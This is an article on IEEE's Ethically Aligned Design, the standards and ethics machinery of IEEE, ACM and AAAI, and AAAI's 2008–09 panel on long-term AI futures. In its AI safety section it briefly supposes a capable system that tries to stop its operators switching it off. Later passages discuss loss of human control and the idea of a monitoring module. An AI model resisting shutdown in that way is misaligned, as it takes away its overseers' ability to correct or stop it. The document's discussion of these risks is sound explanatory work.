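# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and how professional bodies took up AI risk and AI ethics

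## What IEEE is and what its documents can bind

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a report on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body of engineers. IEEE published two drafts, in 2016 and 2017, and a First Edition in 2019. The Global Initiative, a volunteer programme that IEEE launched in April 2016, wrote the report and proposed technical standards on matters such as transparency and data privacy. Both drafts had a section on AI systems that match or exceed human ability, which the First Edition left out. Other professional bodies worked on the same questions before and after the report, through study panels, codes of ethics and policy statements. How much any of this could change what companies build depends on what kind of organisations these bodies are and how binding their documents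 are.

### Three professional bodies

A professional body is a membership organisation of practitioners that sets norms for its field without the force of law. IEEE is a non-profit under New York law. When the first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared in 2016, it had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries, working in electric power, telecommunications, electronics and computing. Its Standards Association (IEEE SA) develops technical standards, the best known of which are the 802.11 family behind Wi-Fi.

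The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the corresponding society for computer scientists and software practitioners. It publishes journals and holds conferences, and its policy committees for the United States and Europe offer technical expertise to lawmakers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a smaller scientific society of AI researchers, known mainly for its annual conference. Neither has a standards operation comparable to IEEE's.

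None of the three bodies licenses people to practise, so expulsion from ACM does not stop a programmer from writing software the way losing a medical licence stops a doctor from treating patients. The bodies have even less power over companies. A company can join IEEE SA as an "entity member" for annual dues of $4,200 to $16,000, depending on the type of organisation and its revenue (*IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*, 2026). The association's Board of Governors can suspend or expel a member by a two-thirds vote for breaking the rules or for unethical or unlawful conduct. An expelled company loses its vote in standards work but can keep selling its products.

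### Four kinds of document

A code of ethics governs people's conduct. IEEE's Board of Directors adopts the IEEE code, and ACM's Council adopts ACM's. According to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*, every IEEE member agrees on joining to abide by the code. Anyone with personal knowledge of a violation may complain, but IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) limits complaints to those about members, staff and outsiders who take part in IEEE activities. IEEE's bylaws (2022) provide for expulsion, suspension, loss of member grade and censure. Milder cases can end in what IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* page describes as educational interventions.

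ACM's enforcement procedure is similar. It covers members of the association and of its special interest groups, and ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics judges the complaints. These procedures do get used. Communications of the ACM reported that in early 2020 ACM and IEEE convened a joint committee, with professional investigators, over one researcher's actions around two computer-architecture conferences. Gotterbarn, a past chair of the ethics committee, has written about a case of repeated violations that ended with loss of membership and a ban. The 2020 investigation, though, concerned behaviour at academic conferences, not a product. If a company ships a harmful system, IEEE or ACM can only ask, under its code, whether an identifiable member behaved badly.

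*Ethically Aligned Design* is a paper from Industry Connections, the IEEE SA programme for exploratory work that may lead to standards. The organisers of an activity submit an initiation document, which a committee reviews and a governance board approves. IEEE SA charters each activity for two years at a time, with extensions on request. The board approves the activity and its planned outputs, but the resulting text gets much lighter scrutiny. Under the rules in IEEE SA's *White Paper vs IEEE Standard* (2024), which postdate *Ethically Aligned Design*, the group that wrote a white paper reviews it, the Industry Connections committee may also review it, and IEEE SA checks that the paper is readable and that its content fits its topic. White papers do not go through the formal ballot that a standard must pass.

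Industry Connections activities "do not themselves develop IEEE standards" (IEEE SA, 2023). Their papers carry IEEE SA's *Notice and Disclaimer of Liability*, which states that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", offers it "with all faults" and disclaims responsibility for the opinions in it. The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* invited organisations and individuals to adopt parts of it at their discretion, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A paper of this kind can, however, lead to further work, and IEEE SA's *Welcome to the Industry Connections Program* accordingly lists proposals for standards first among the programme's outputs.

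A consensus standard is a document developed by a working group and approved by formal ballot. Organizations can claim that their products or processes conform to it. The IEEE SA Standards Board gives final approval, which means that IEEE considers the document consistent with both good engineering practice and a consensus of the industries, governments or public interests it affects. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes standards proper from recommended practices and guides. Standards proper contain mandatory requirements and use "shall", recommended practices state IEEE's preferred procedures and use "should", and guides suggest alternatives without a clear recommendation.

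"Mandatory" here means required of anyone who claims to conform. IEEE standards are voluntary, and IEEE takes no action against a manufacturer who ignores one. A standard becomes binding only when a regulator writes it into its rules or a customer writes it into a contract. The National Electrical Safety Code, which IEEE publishes and revises every five years to protect utility workers and the public, has legal force in much of the United States because states have adopted it.

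Certification is another separate step, in which somebody examines a product or system and attests that it meets a standard. The governors of IEEE SA may set up groups to do this in IEEE's name, with the approval of IEEE's Board of Directors. A manufacturer can also put the standard's number on its packaging without an examination. IEEE SA treats unauthorised use of the number as the manufacturer's own declaration, and requires the manufacturer to indicate that IEEE has not certified, endorsed or approved the product. A company without a certificate faces only the consequences that its customers or regulators choose to impose.

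### How an IEEE standard is made

Work begins in a standards committee, typically one in an IEEE technical society. The committee files a Project Authorization Request, a form that sets the scope of the proposed standard. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a group has six months from its first meeting to file and can get one six-month extension. The New Standards Committee reviews the request, and the Standards Board decides whether to approve it. An approved project gets a number beginning with P, such as P7000, and has four years to finish. If that time runs out and nobody has requested an extension, the project may be administratively withdrawn.

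A working group writes the draft. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require its meetings to be open to all interested parties, and everyone present must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. A group can use either the individual or the entity method. In the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications, and only officers must pay a membership fee. In the entity method, the participants are companies, agencies and universities, whose representatives may act on their instructions. Each voting entity must be a paying member, and a project needs at least three of them. The bylaws forbid any one interest or organisation to dominate. If one does so in the individual method, the default remedy is to combine the votes of everyone affiliated with it into a single vote.

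The finished draft goes to a balloting group. Any IEEE SA member may join the group, and non-members may join for a fee. Balloters classify themselves by their relation to the subject, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than one-third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. A 60-day public review, in which anyone may comment but not vote, opens at the same time.

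For the ballot to count, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and abstentions must stay below 30% of the ballots returned. The draft then needs 75% approval, by a rule with a wrinkle in it: a negative vote enters the calculation only if the voter attaches comments. With *A* approvals and *N* negative votes with comments, the draft passes if

*A* / (*A* + *N*) ≥ 0.75.

Suppose a group has 100 members and 84 return ballots. Of these, 51 approve, 15 object with comments, six object without comments and 12 abstain. The return rate is 84% and the abstention rate is about 14%. Approval is 51/66, or 77%, because abstentions and objections without comments are excluded, so the draft passes. If the six had also commented, approval would have been 51/72, or about 71%, and the draft would have failed.

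A comment resolution group must consider every comment on a draft and explain any that it rejects or alters. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the balloting group in a recirculation ballot of at least ten days, which includes each objector's name and exact words. Once approval reaches 75%, later comments may address only the parts that changed, the parts those changes affect and the parts still in dispute. A minority cannot veto a draft. If talks with the remaining objectors stall, IEEE SA tells the committee to send the draft forward, because IEEE has an obligation to the majority to publish quickly.

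A Standards Review Committee next checks that the procedure was followed. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, it looks at whether the title fits the authorised scope, whether the balloting group was balanced and whether every comment got a response. The Standards Board then votes, and approval takes 75% of the voting members present. Anyone harmed by the outcome may appeal on procedural grounds. IEEE SA does not hear appeals on technical decisions or appeals that rest solely on ethical considerations, and it refers the ethical ones to IEEE's conduct committees. Someone who thought an AI standard morally wrong but had no procedural complaint would therefore have to persuade others before the ballot closed.

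A standard becomes inactive if a revision is not completed within ten years of its publication, according to IEEE SA's *Maintenance of IEEE Standards FAQs*. The responsible committee should revise it earlier if any of its material becomes obsolete or incorrect, and a revision goes through the same process as a new standard. A committee can also retire a standard sooner by ballot, which requires a 50% return and 75% approval under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*.

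A cycle of four years to write a standard and ten years of active life is slow for AI. IEEE SA also offers a trial-use standard, which lasts at most three years and is meant for technologies so new that the concepts are still forming, but it must pass through the same authorisation and ballot. The balance rule is another difficulty, because it depends on a subject already having producers, users and other interested parties. A standard for systems that nobody has built would have few of these.

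### AI ethics and AI safety

*Ethically Aligned Design* covers both the AI ethics agenda and the AI safety agenda. The ethics agenda concerns rights, fairness, privacy, accountability and well-being in AI systems that are in use or close to it. The safety agenda concerns preventing capable AI systems from behaving in harmful ways that their makers did not intend.

The first draft of Ethically Aligned Design raises a privacy problem that is a matter of ethics alone. IEEE observed that data that seem trivial to share can be used to infer things a person would not want to share. A retailer might infer from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant before she has told her family. The software does what the retailer wants, and making it more reliable would make the wrong worse.

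A safety problem could arise if the makers of a very capable system told it to maximise some measured quantity. The system might find that its operators could switch it off, which would lower the total, and try to prevent them, though nobody wanted it to. The first draft of Ethically Aligned Design warned more generally that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems gain autonomy and range, and that engineers may find it hard to retrofit safety.

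The draft's criticism of "black-box components", parts whose inner workings nobody can inspect, belongs to both AI ethics and AI risk. If such a system refuses someone a loan, the applicant cannot find out why or contest the reasons. An engineer testing the same kind of system cannot tell whether it will also behave well in situations the tests didn't cover. Research that made these systems easier to inspect would help both people. Many problems fall near the border between the two fields. A hiring model that marks down women is a standard example in AI ethics, but its makers seldom intended it to do so, so the division is partly one of emphasis.

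The more ambitious part of the safety agenda concerns what the first draft loosely called "future highly capable AI systems". Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is capable across most of the domains in which humans are capable, and superintelligence (ASI) means one that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. "Most" is imprecise, so two people who accept this definition of AGI can still disagree over whether a particular system meets it. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation, including permanent loss of human control over AI. AI safety also covers smaller harms, such as a delivery robot injuring someone's foot. Catastrophic risk does not depend on AGI, since people could do enormous damage with a less general system that was good at designing pathogens.

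By 2015 newspapers were covering such risks. Machine learning had improved quickly since 2012, especially at recognising images, and in early 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose stated aim was general intelligence. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than humans could escape their control. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk was also issuing warnings. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and many leading AI researchers signed it. A second letter, in July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Some engineers disliked the tone of the coverage. IEEE later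 said that one purpose of its initiative was "to move beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded the technology.

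## AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–2009

In 2008, eight years before the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a group of prominent AI researchers to study how their field might affect society in the long run and whether people could lose control of intelligent machines. He led the study with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panellists concluded that the most alarming outcomes were unlikely, but they never published their reasons in any detail.

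### Why Horvitz commissioned the study

The alarming outcomes went back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later popularised the idea as the "singularity", a moment after which the human era would be over. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to bring great wealth and longer lives, but Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect unnerving.

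In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI researchers would sooner or later have to make some statement, given the "rising voice of the technorati" and the number of people worried about intelligent machines. He was already sceptical of some technologists' hopes, which he compared to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

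In its published charge, AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including "human-level" abilities and beyond. The panel was also to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and to discuss what people could do in advance, such as writing guidelines for research or policies that would constrain how autonomous systems behave.

### Members and method

The panel had 25 members, nearly all of them computer scientists. They included Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on machine learning and robotics at Stanford, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on pace, concerns and control, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz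 the one on ethical and legal challenges.

After several months of telephone calls and e-mail, the panel met in private at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's page lists 19 members as present. On 15 July the two chairs and six other panellists gave a public briefing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists the briefing as a one-hour session. The chairs released an interim report in August.

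Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel included nobody from machine ethics, the field that studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. They had just published a book on the subject. Vinge and Kurzweil, whose ideas the panel assessed, were not members either.

### What the three subgroups found

McAllester's subgroup began with popular expectations of AI, from Kurzweil's utopia to films about rebellious robots. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the members felt the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of putting AI to use. The panel also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Overall, its members were sceptical of such an explosion, a "coming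 singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

They still agreed on the value of more research into how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise surprises. Verifying a system means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within specified limits. For a lift, an engineer can list every combination of door position and movement and prove that no sequence of button presses makes the lift move with its doors open. A robot that learns from experience in a busy street is much harder to verify, because nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet or what it will learn from them. Progress on this problem would help with everyday software failures and any future loss of control, so even a panellist who dismissed the singularity could support the research.

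Some panellists wanted to go further and study the intelligence explosion itself. They recommended defining the term better and describing more clearly the forms that accelerating intelligence might take. They thought technical work would show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

The subgroup also suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It advised researchers to explain the benefits of AI and direct attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

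Tambe's subgroup dealt with those shorter-term problems. AAAI had described the subgroup's subject as the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but the interim report does not forecast when any would occur. The members recommended more research on using AI to protect privacy, for example by letting a service adapt to its users without exposing their personal information. They also wanted machines to work better alongside people, to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and to hand control back to a human smoothly.

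Their most specific warning was that criminals might use future viruses and worms that learn about a person or an organisation over a long period, from many sources, and then carry out a costly attack in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case in 2009, but the panel favoured starting on defences, such as better intrusion detection, before the first one occurred.

Waltz's subgroup looked at systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon. Its members asked whether existing law could settle who was liable when such a system caused harm that nobody had foreseen. They also discussed machines that simulate emotion. Horvitz had built one, a voice-based program that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen answered, "Oh no, sorry to hear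 that." A physician told Horvitz that responding to patients' emotions was a great idea, since he had no time to do it himself. The subgroup wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to study the effects of machines that appear to care but don't.

### Whether the panel could justify its confidence

In 2010 a critic who had seen the interim report objected that the panel had published nothing to justify its position on an intelligence explosion. The complaint is fair, because the first subgroup had proposed explaining why scientists were comfortable, and Horvitz and Selman reported that proposal but did not give the reasons.

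Horvitz and Selman come closest to making an argument when they compare their meeting with an earlier one at Asilomar. In 1975 molecular biologists met there to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. They had already suspended certain experiments because of possible biohazards, and the meeting's guidelines allowed the work to resume. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for this history, but they thought the two situations had little in common beyond the idea that scientists should be socially responsible. The biologists faced a sudden advance and had to act quickly, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers were somewhat disappointed by the pace.

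This is a good reason for not calling a moratorium in 2009, since there was no particular experiment to stop. It is a much weaker reason for thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely in the long term, which was the panel's subject. In Good's argument, machines cannot set off a chain of improvements until they are at least as good as people at designing machines. Decades of gradual progress before that threshold are therefore to be expected whether or not an explosion follows. To answer Good, the panel needed to argue that machines will never reach the threshold, that each round of improvement would be small or slow, or that people could keep control throughout. Members may have made these arguments at Asilomar, but the interim report contains none of them.

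The panel could have defended itself better by appealing to the burden of proof. By 2009 believers in the singularity had made many predictions but given little technical detail, and scientists are entitled to doubt a claim that nobody has stated precisely. Some panellists, though, thought that "intelligence explosion" needed a better definition and that its likelihood needed study, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's recommendation to assure the public that the likelihood was low. A member could hold both views by treating the low estimate as provisional, but the advice on outreach does not mention that qualification.

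The judgement of 25 accomplished researchers is some evidence even without the arguments behind it, and they knew better than most people how far the systems of 2009 were from human abilities. But the interim report doesn't give the number who held each view, and one dissenter, McAllester, chaired the subgroup on control. In *The Singularity*, a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, Lance (2009) recounts a conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that later a computer would improve itself and repeat the process, which is Good's argument in brief. Lance disagreed, arguing that human self-awareness and reasoning are beyond any machine.

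McAllester also called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. He thought that early general AI would be safe because it would not be very intelligent, and that researchers could use it to test ways of making later systems friendly. An account of the panel that included his reasoning would have let readers weigh it against the majority's more reassuring view.

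A 2012 reprint of the interim report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), appeared with replies from Itamar Arel and Vinge. Arel, the more critical of the two, thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and mentioned "deep machine learning", which passes data through a hierarchy of processing layers, as a promising approach inspired by neuroscience. He argued that researchers should assume human-level AI is plausible and ask how long people would be able to control its course. Vinge had earlier predicted the end of the human era, but his reply was mild. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and he saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

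### How the press told it

Most people who heard of the panel in 2009 did so through a New York Times article published on 25 July, shortly before the interim report came out. Readers of its headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", would have got the panel's main conclusion backwards. The article opened with researchers "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. But Horvitz and Selman described a group that was enthusiastic about AI and sceptical of large-scale loss of control, and they proposed no limits on research.

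The article is closer to the chairs' account further down. The New York Times reported that the researchers generally discounted centralised superintelligence and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, but were concerned about criminal uses of AI. Mitchell, who had gone to Asilomar very optimistic, said the meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. That worry was much closer to the second subgroup's work than to the headline.

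The newspaper reported that the researchers discussed threats to jobs from self-driving cars and software assistants, and agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or soon would. It also said that some research might be conducted in a high-security laboratory, as an example of how the panel might guide research. The interim report does not mention jobs or secure laboratories, and it mentions weapons only as one kind of high-stakes decision. The newspaper had spoken to participants before the chairs published, so these topics may well have come up at Asilomar and then been left out of a short summary.

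To Lance, the article read a bit like bad science fiction. Another blogger (*Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, 2009) thought at first that the meeting had kept to near-term issues and didn't sound terribly interesting. After AAAI put the panel's charge on its website in August, the blogger found it more ambitious than the article had suggested and was impressed that AAAI was taking the subject seriously.

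### The final report

Horvitz and Selman had hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the one on recombinant DNA, for both scientists and the public. The New York Times expected it later in 2009. The August document was an interim report, which stated that the final one had not yet appeared. The 2012 reprint kept that sentence unchanged. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel still listed only the chairs' interim report and the slides from the July briefing, so the final report almost certainly never came out.

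Its absence matters because the interim report covered less than AAAI had asked for. AAAI had told the panel to consider the timing of AI successes, guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems. The public got no timetable, no guidelines and no explanation of why scientists were comfortable.

### From the panel to the One Hundred Year Study

The subject returned to the same international conference in 2013, when Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, chaired a 90-minute session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" The speakers included Thrun, from the 2009 panel, and Henry Kautz, a recent AAAI president. This time they also included someone from outside AI research, Anders Sandberg, who worked on large-scale risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bryson, who was also on stage, remembered about 45 minutes of discussion as "intense but cordial"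 (*IJCAI 2013 Panel*, 2013).

Horvitz had concluded that a single study could not settle the questions his panel had raised. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to colleagues at Stanford, which accepted it that June. Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that a standing committee with rotating membership would recruit a new study panel every five years. Each panel would work for about a year and publish a final report, and Stanford would keep a public archive. The 2009 panel had lacked a permanent committee responsible for making sure that reports appeared. Grosz, the standing committee's first chair, had sat on that panel. Her slides for a 2015 presentation, also titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the programme's roots to "the AAAI Asilomar Study".

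Horvitz listed 18 possible topics, and several, including liability and "criminal AI", came directly from the 2009 panel. One of the 18 was loss of control, and he now asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would help to prevent them. He still thought that slow adoption of useful AI, in hospitals for instance, would probably do more damage than the harms that worried some people, and he feared that premature anxiety might shut down valuable research. The 2009 panel had advised telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but Horvitz now wanted studies that could show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or suggest how to make them less likely.

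### Selman on how opinion changed

Selman gave his own account of the change in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides apparently from about 2014. He recalled that the panellists had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency to act. They found the warnings of risk, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

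The main reason he gave was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For half a century researchers had built methods for reasoning, searching and planning that relied on a description of the surroundings, but they usually had no system that could supply one. Selman said that even Stanley, Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, drove around "blind". Once perception started to work, researchers could connect it to all these existing methods. If he was right, the disappointing pace that the panel had cited in 2009 was partly due to this one bottleneck, and removing it could speed up many areas at once.

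The advance in perception came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they worked well. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to AI. He still thought important problems were unsolved, including common sense. A person who reads that a large ball crashed right through a table because it was made of Styrofoam knows at once that "it" means the table, but programs of the time struggled with such sentences.

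Selman's phrase "a good fraction" was his impression, and he gave no figures. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* summarises a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which respondents on average expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. People who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to answer. A single survey cannot show how far opinion had moved since 2009, but the results are hard to reconcile with a field that thought the whole subject fanciful.

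Selman did not think the panel had been wrong for its time. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled a general view that it was "almost too early to worry", and he still thought worry would have been premature in 2009, when AI was mostly an academic subject. He credited the later change in opinion to systems that worked and to people such as Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had pressed the issue. By 2021 he regarded an existential threat from AI as real, though on an uncertain timescale. His defence is a good reply to the charge that the panel should have demanded restrictions. It is less convincing on research, which can take decades to produce results, and it does not justify the advice to reassure the public, since an event can be too distant to plan for and still be likely eventually.

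Researchers who agreed that human-level AI was approaching did not necessarily agree on how to respond. In his slides, Selman described another difference between AI and recombinant DNA research. The biologists' experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and physical containment had done much to reduce it. He thought AI researchers might agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars also needed autonomy. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves. One option was a separate AI module that would monitor another system as it ran. The other was provable limits on a system's behaviour, which would depend on the verification research that the panel had recommended in 2009.

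## The IEEE initiative and its first draft, 2015–2016

Much of *Ethically Aligned Design* grew out of robot ethics, a field that roboticists in Europe began to organise in 2004. They were thinking about machines that engineers were already building or would soon build. Several later wrote parts of the IEEE draft.

### Robot ethics before the initiative

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. A 2004 symposium in Sanremo proposed a technical committee on the subject for IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, according to *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010). The society created one that year, and IRI's *Outreach initiative* lists "unintended warfare uses of robotics research results" among its declared concerns. IEEE therefore had a robot ethics committee 12 years before it launched the Global Initiative, but only within one of its technical societies. Veruggio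 chaired the committee and did not want to rush into writing rules. He argued in *Model behaviour* that a charter needs answers and that roboethics was still looking for the right questions.

The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) paid for the first large attempt to list the ethical problems of robotics. More than 50 scientists and scholars contributed to its roadmap, which followed a workshop in Genoa in early 2006. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio explained that they looked only ten years ahead and set aside as premature any problems that would arise if robots acquired consciousness or free will. They studied the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, but not any ethics that engineers might build into the machines. Veruggio wanted roboticists to start addressing ethical problems before a disaster or a public outcry forced them to, as had happened in nuclear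 physics.

A ten-year limit was sensible for a roadmap. But Veruggio also said that one of the most ambitious aims of robotics was to build a robot that could match or even surpass human intelligence, and the limit meant that nobody was responsible for asking what would happen if robotics achieved this. "Long-term" also meant something else in this field. An anthropologist who sorted roboticists by their attitude to ethics gave the gap between rich and poor countries as an example of a long-term concern.

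Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, published its principles of robotics online in 2011. One was that people, not robots, are the responsible agents. Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who later co-chaired the IEEE initiative's General Principles committee, called the British principles the initiative's "modest but influential predecessor".

Winfield also helped to write British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) calls it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. In an ordinary safety procedure, an engineer lists the ways a machine could injure someone and then reduces each risk. BS 8611 extends this procedure to 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental.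 Deception is one of the societal hazards. If a lonely man might come to believe that his robot cares about him, the designer should find a way to make that less likely and then check that it works. The procedure is practical, but the designer has to know fairly well what the robot will do.

### How the initiative began

Eileen Lach, IEEE's general counsel and chief compliance officer, and Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of its Standards Association, were already planning work on AI ethics when they met John Havens. He had worked in public relations and written a book about AI, *Heartificial Intelligence*, which he presented at the South by Southwest festival at IEEE's invitation. Lach, who was in the audience, introduced him to Karachalios, and Havens showed Karachalios an early version of the idea that became *Ethically Aligned Design*. Havens, who became the IEEE initiative's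 executive director, told this story in a personal account in 2019. He credited Karachalios with the report's existence, and Karachalios called him "the catalyst".

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Newman from the Standards Association, dates the first informal work to late 2015. The public launch followed in April 2016. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, chaired the executive committee. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister, was vice-chair and led the law committee. Karachalios provided the Standards Association's backing, and Lach edited the whole final draft from a legal standpoint.

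The committees worked mostly by telephone. Winfield found the timetable very demanding and doubted that they would have finished without Havens's energy. In late August 2016 they met in The Hague, alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, to revise their draft chapters. Those present included Wendell Wallach, who had complained in 2009 that AAAI's panel had nobody from machine ethics, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The draft came out less than four months later, with the placeholder "Published Month 20xx" still on its copyright page.

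### Between fear and admiration

In IEEE's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, Karachalios gave two reasons for the initiative. IEEE wanted to move past both fear and uncritical admiration, and to show that aligning technology with ethical values would help innovation "while diminishing fear in the process".

Fear appears in both reasons, but admiration appears only in the first. On this account, fear is mainly an obstacle that good engineering will reduce so that people accept the technology. But people sometimes fear a technology because they have evidence that it is dangerous. In that case, engineers need to deal with the danger, and reducing the fear is secondary.

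This attitude affected the draft in small ways. Its chapters originally listed "Concerns", but the committees changed the word to "Issues" after Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher on the executive committee, remarked in The Hague that it might sound negative. The General Principles committee wanted public education that would minimise "non-productive" fear. The economics committee complained that press coverage of robots and jobs swung between doom and utopia, and proposed an independent clearinghouse to supply journalists and policymakers with reliable statistics. That is a better remedy than the reassurance AAAI's panel had recommended in 2009, since statistics can also show that a worry is justified.

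The draft still discussed dangers despite this aim. One committee wrote about AGI and superintelligence, and another warned of new weapons of mass destruction. Karachalios had a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety and had worked on simulations of large nuclear accidents. He wrote that acting first and thinking later "may take humanity to places where nobody wants to go". The aim seems to have influenced the draft's tone more than its choice of subjects. Still, it rested on the assumption that the truth lay somewhere between two attitudes, which does not support any particular estimate of the risk.

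The organisers also hoped that ethics would be profitable. In *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI* (2017), Chatila, Firth-Butterfield, Havens and Karachalios wrote that they wanted ethics "to become the new green". The draft's committee on design methods predicted that companies that put respect for individuals above growth would gain a competitive advantage. This is plausible for privacy, since customers can choose a product that protects their data, but less so for a catastrophe, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

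### Structure and status

The first draft appeared on 13 December 2016, with contributions from more than a hundred people in universities, companies and governments. The initiative's mission was for every "technologist" to have the education, training and power to put ethical considerations first. The term covered anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or "messaging" of AI and robots. The organisers wanted progress to be measured by human well-being, a concept they drew from Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, or flourishing.

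Eight committees wrote one section each. The executive summary lists 59 issues, distributed as follows.

| Section | Issues | An example |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | 4 | How to ensure that AI does not infringe human rights |
| Embedding values | 7 | A system may face norms that conflict |
| Research and design methods | 12 | Degree programmes leave out ethics |
| AGI and superintelligence | 4 | Adding safety later may be difficult |
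| Personal data | 8 | Apparently trivial data can reveal private facts |
| Autonomous weapons | 11 | Attackers could use them covertly |
| Economics and humanitarian issues | 9 | Technology is changing too fast for existing retraining |
| Law | 4 | How to guarantee legal accountability for harm |

Each issue has a background passage and one or more candidate recommendations, usually with further reading. The personal data committee, for instance, asked whether a person could have an "algorithmic guardian". It argued in the background passage that people would share more data with researchers if they could set their own terms. It recommended software that would keep track of what its owner had agreed to share, negotiate with companies and withdraw consent if a company broke the conditions.

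The word "candidate" meant that a recommendation was not final. The organisers called the IEEE draft a "working reference tool". According to its disclaimers, it was not a standard, a code of conduct, a professional code of ethics, a position, a policy statement or a "formal report". A person's name on a committee list showed only membership, because members might not have reached consensus on the text, and nothing in it committed their employers. Lach affirmed the importance of the initiative's contribution, which did not amount to endorsing its recommendations.

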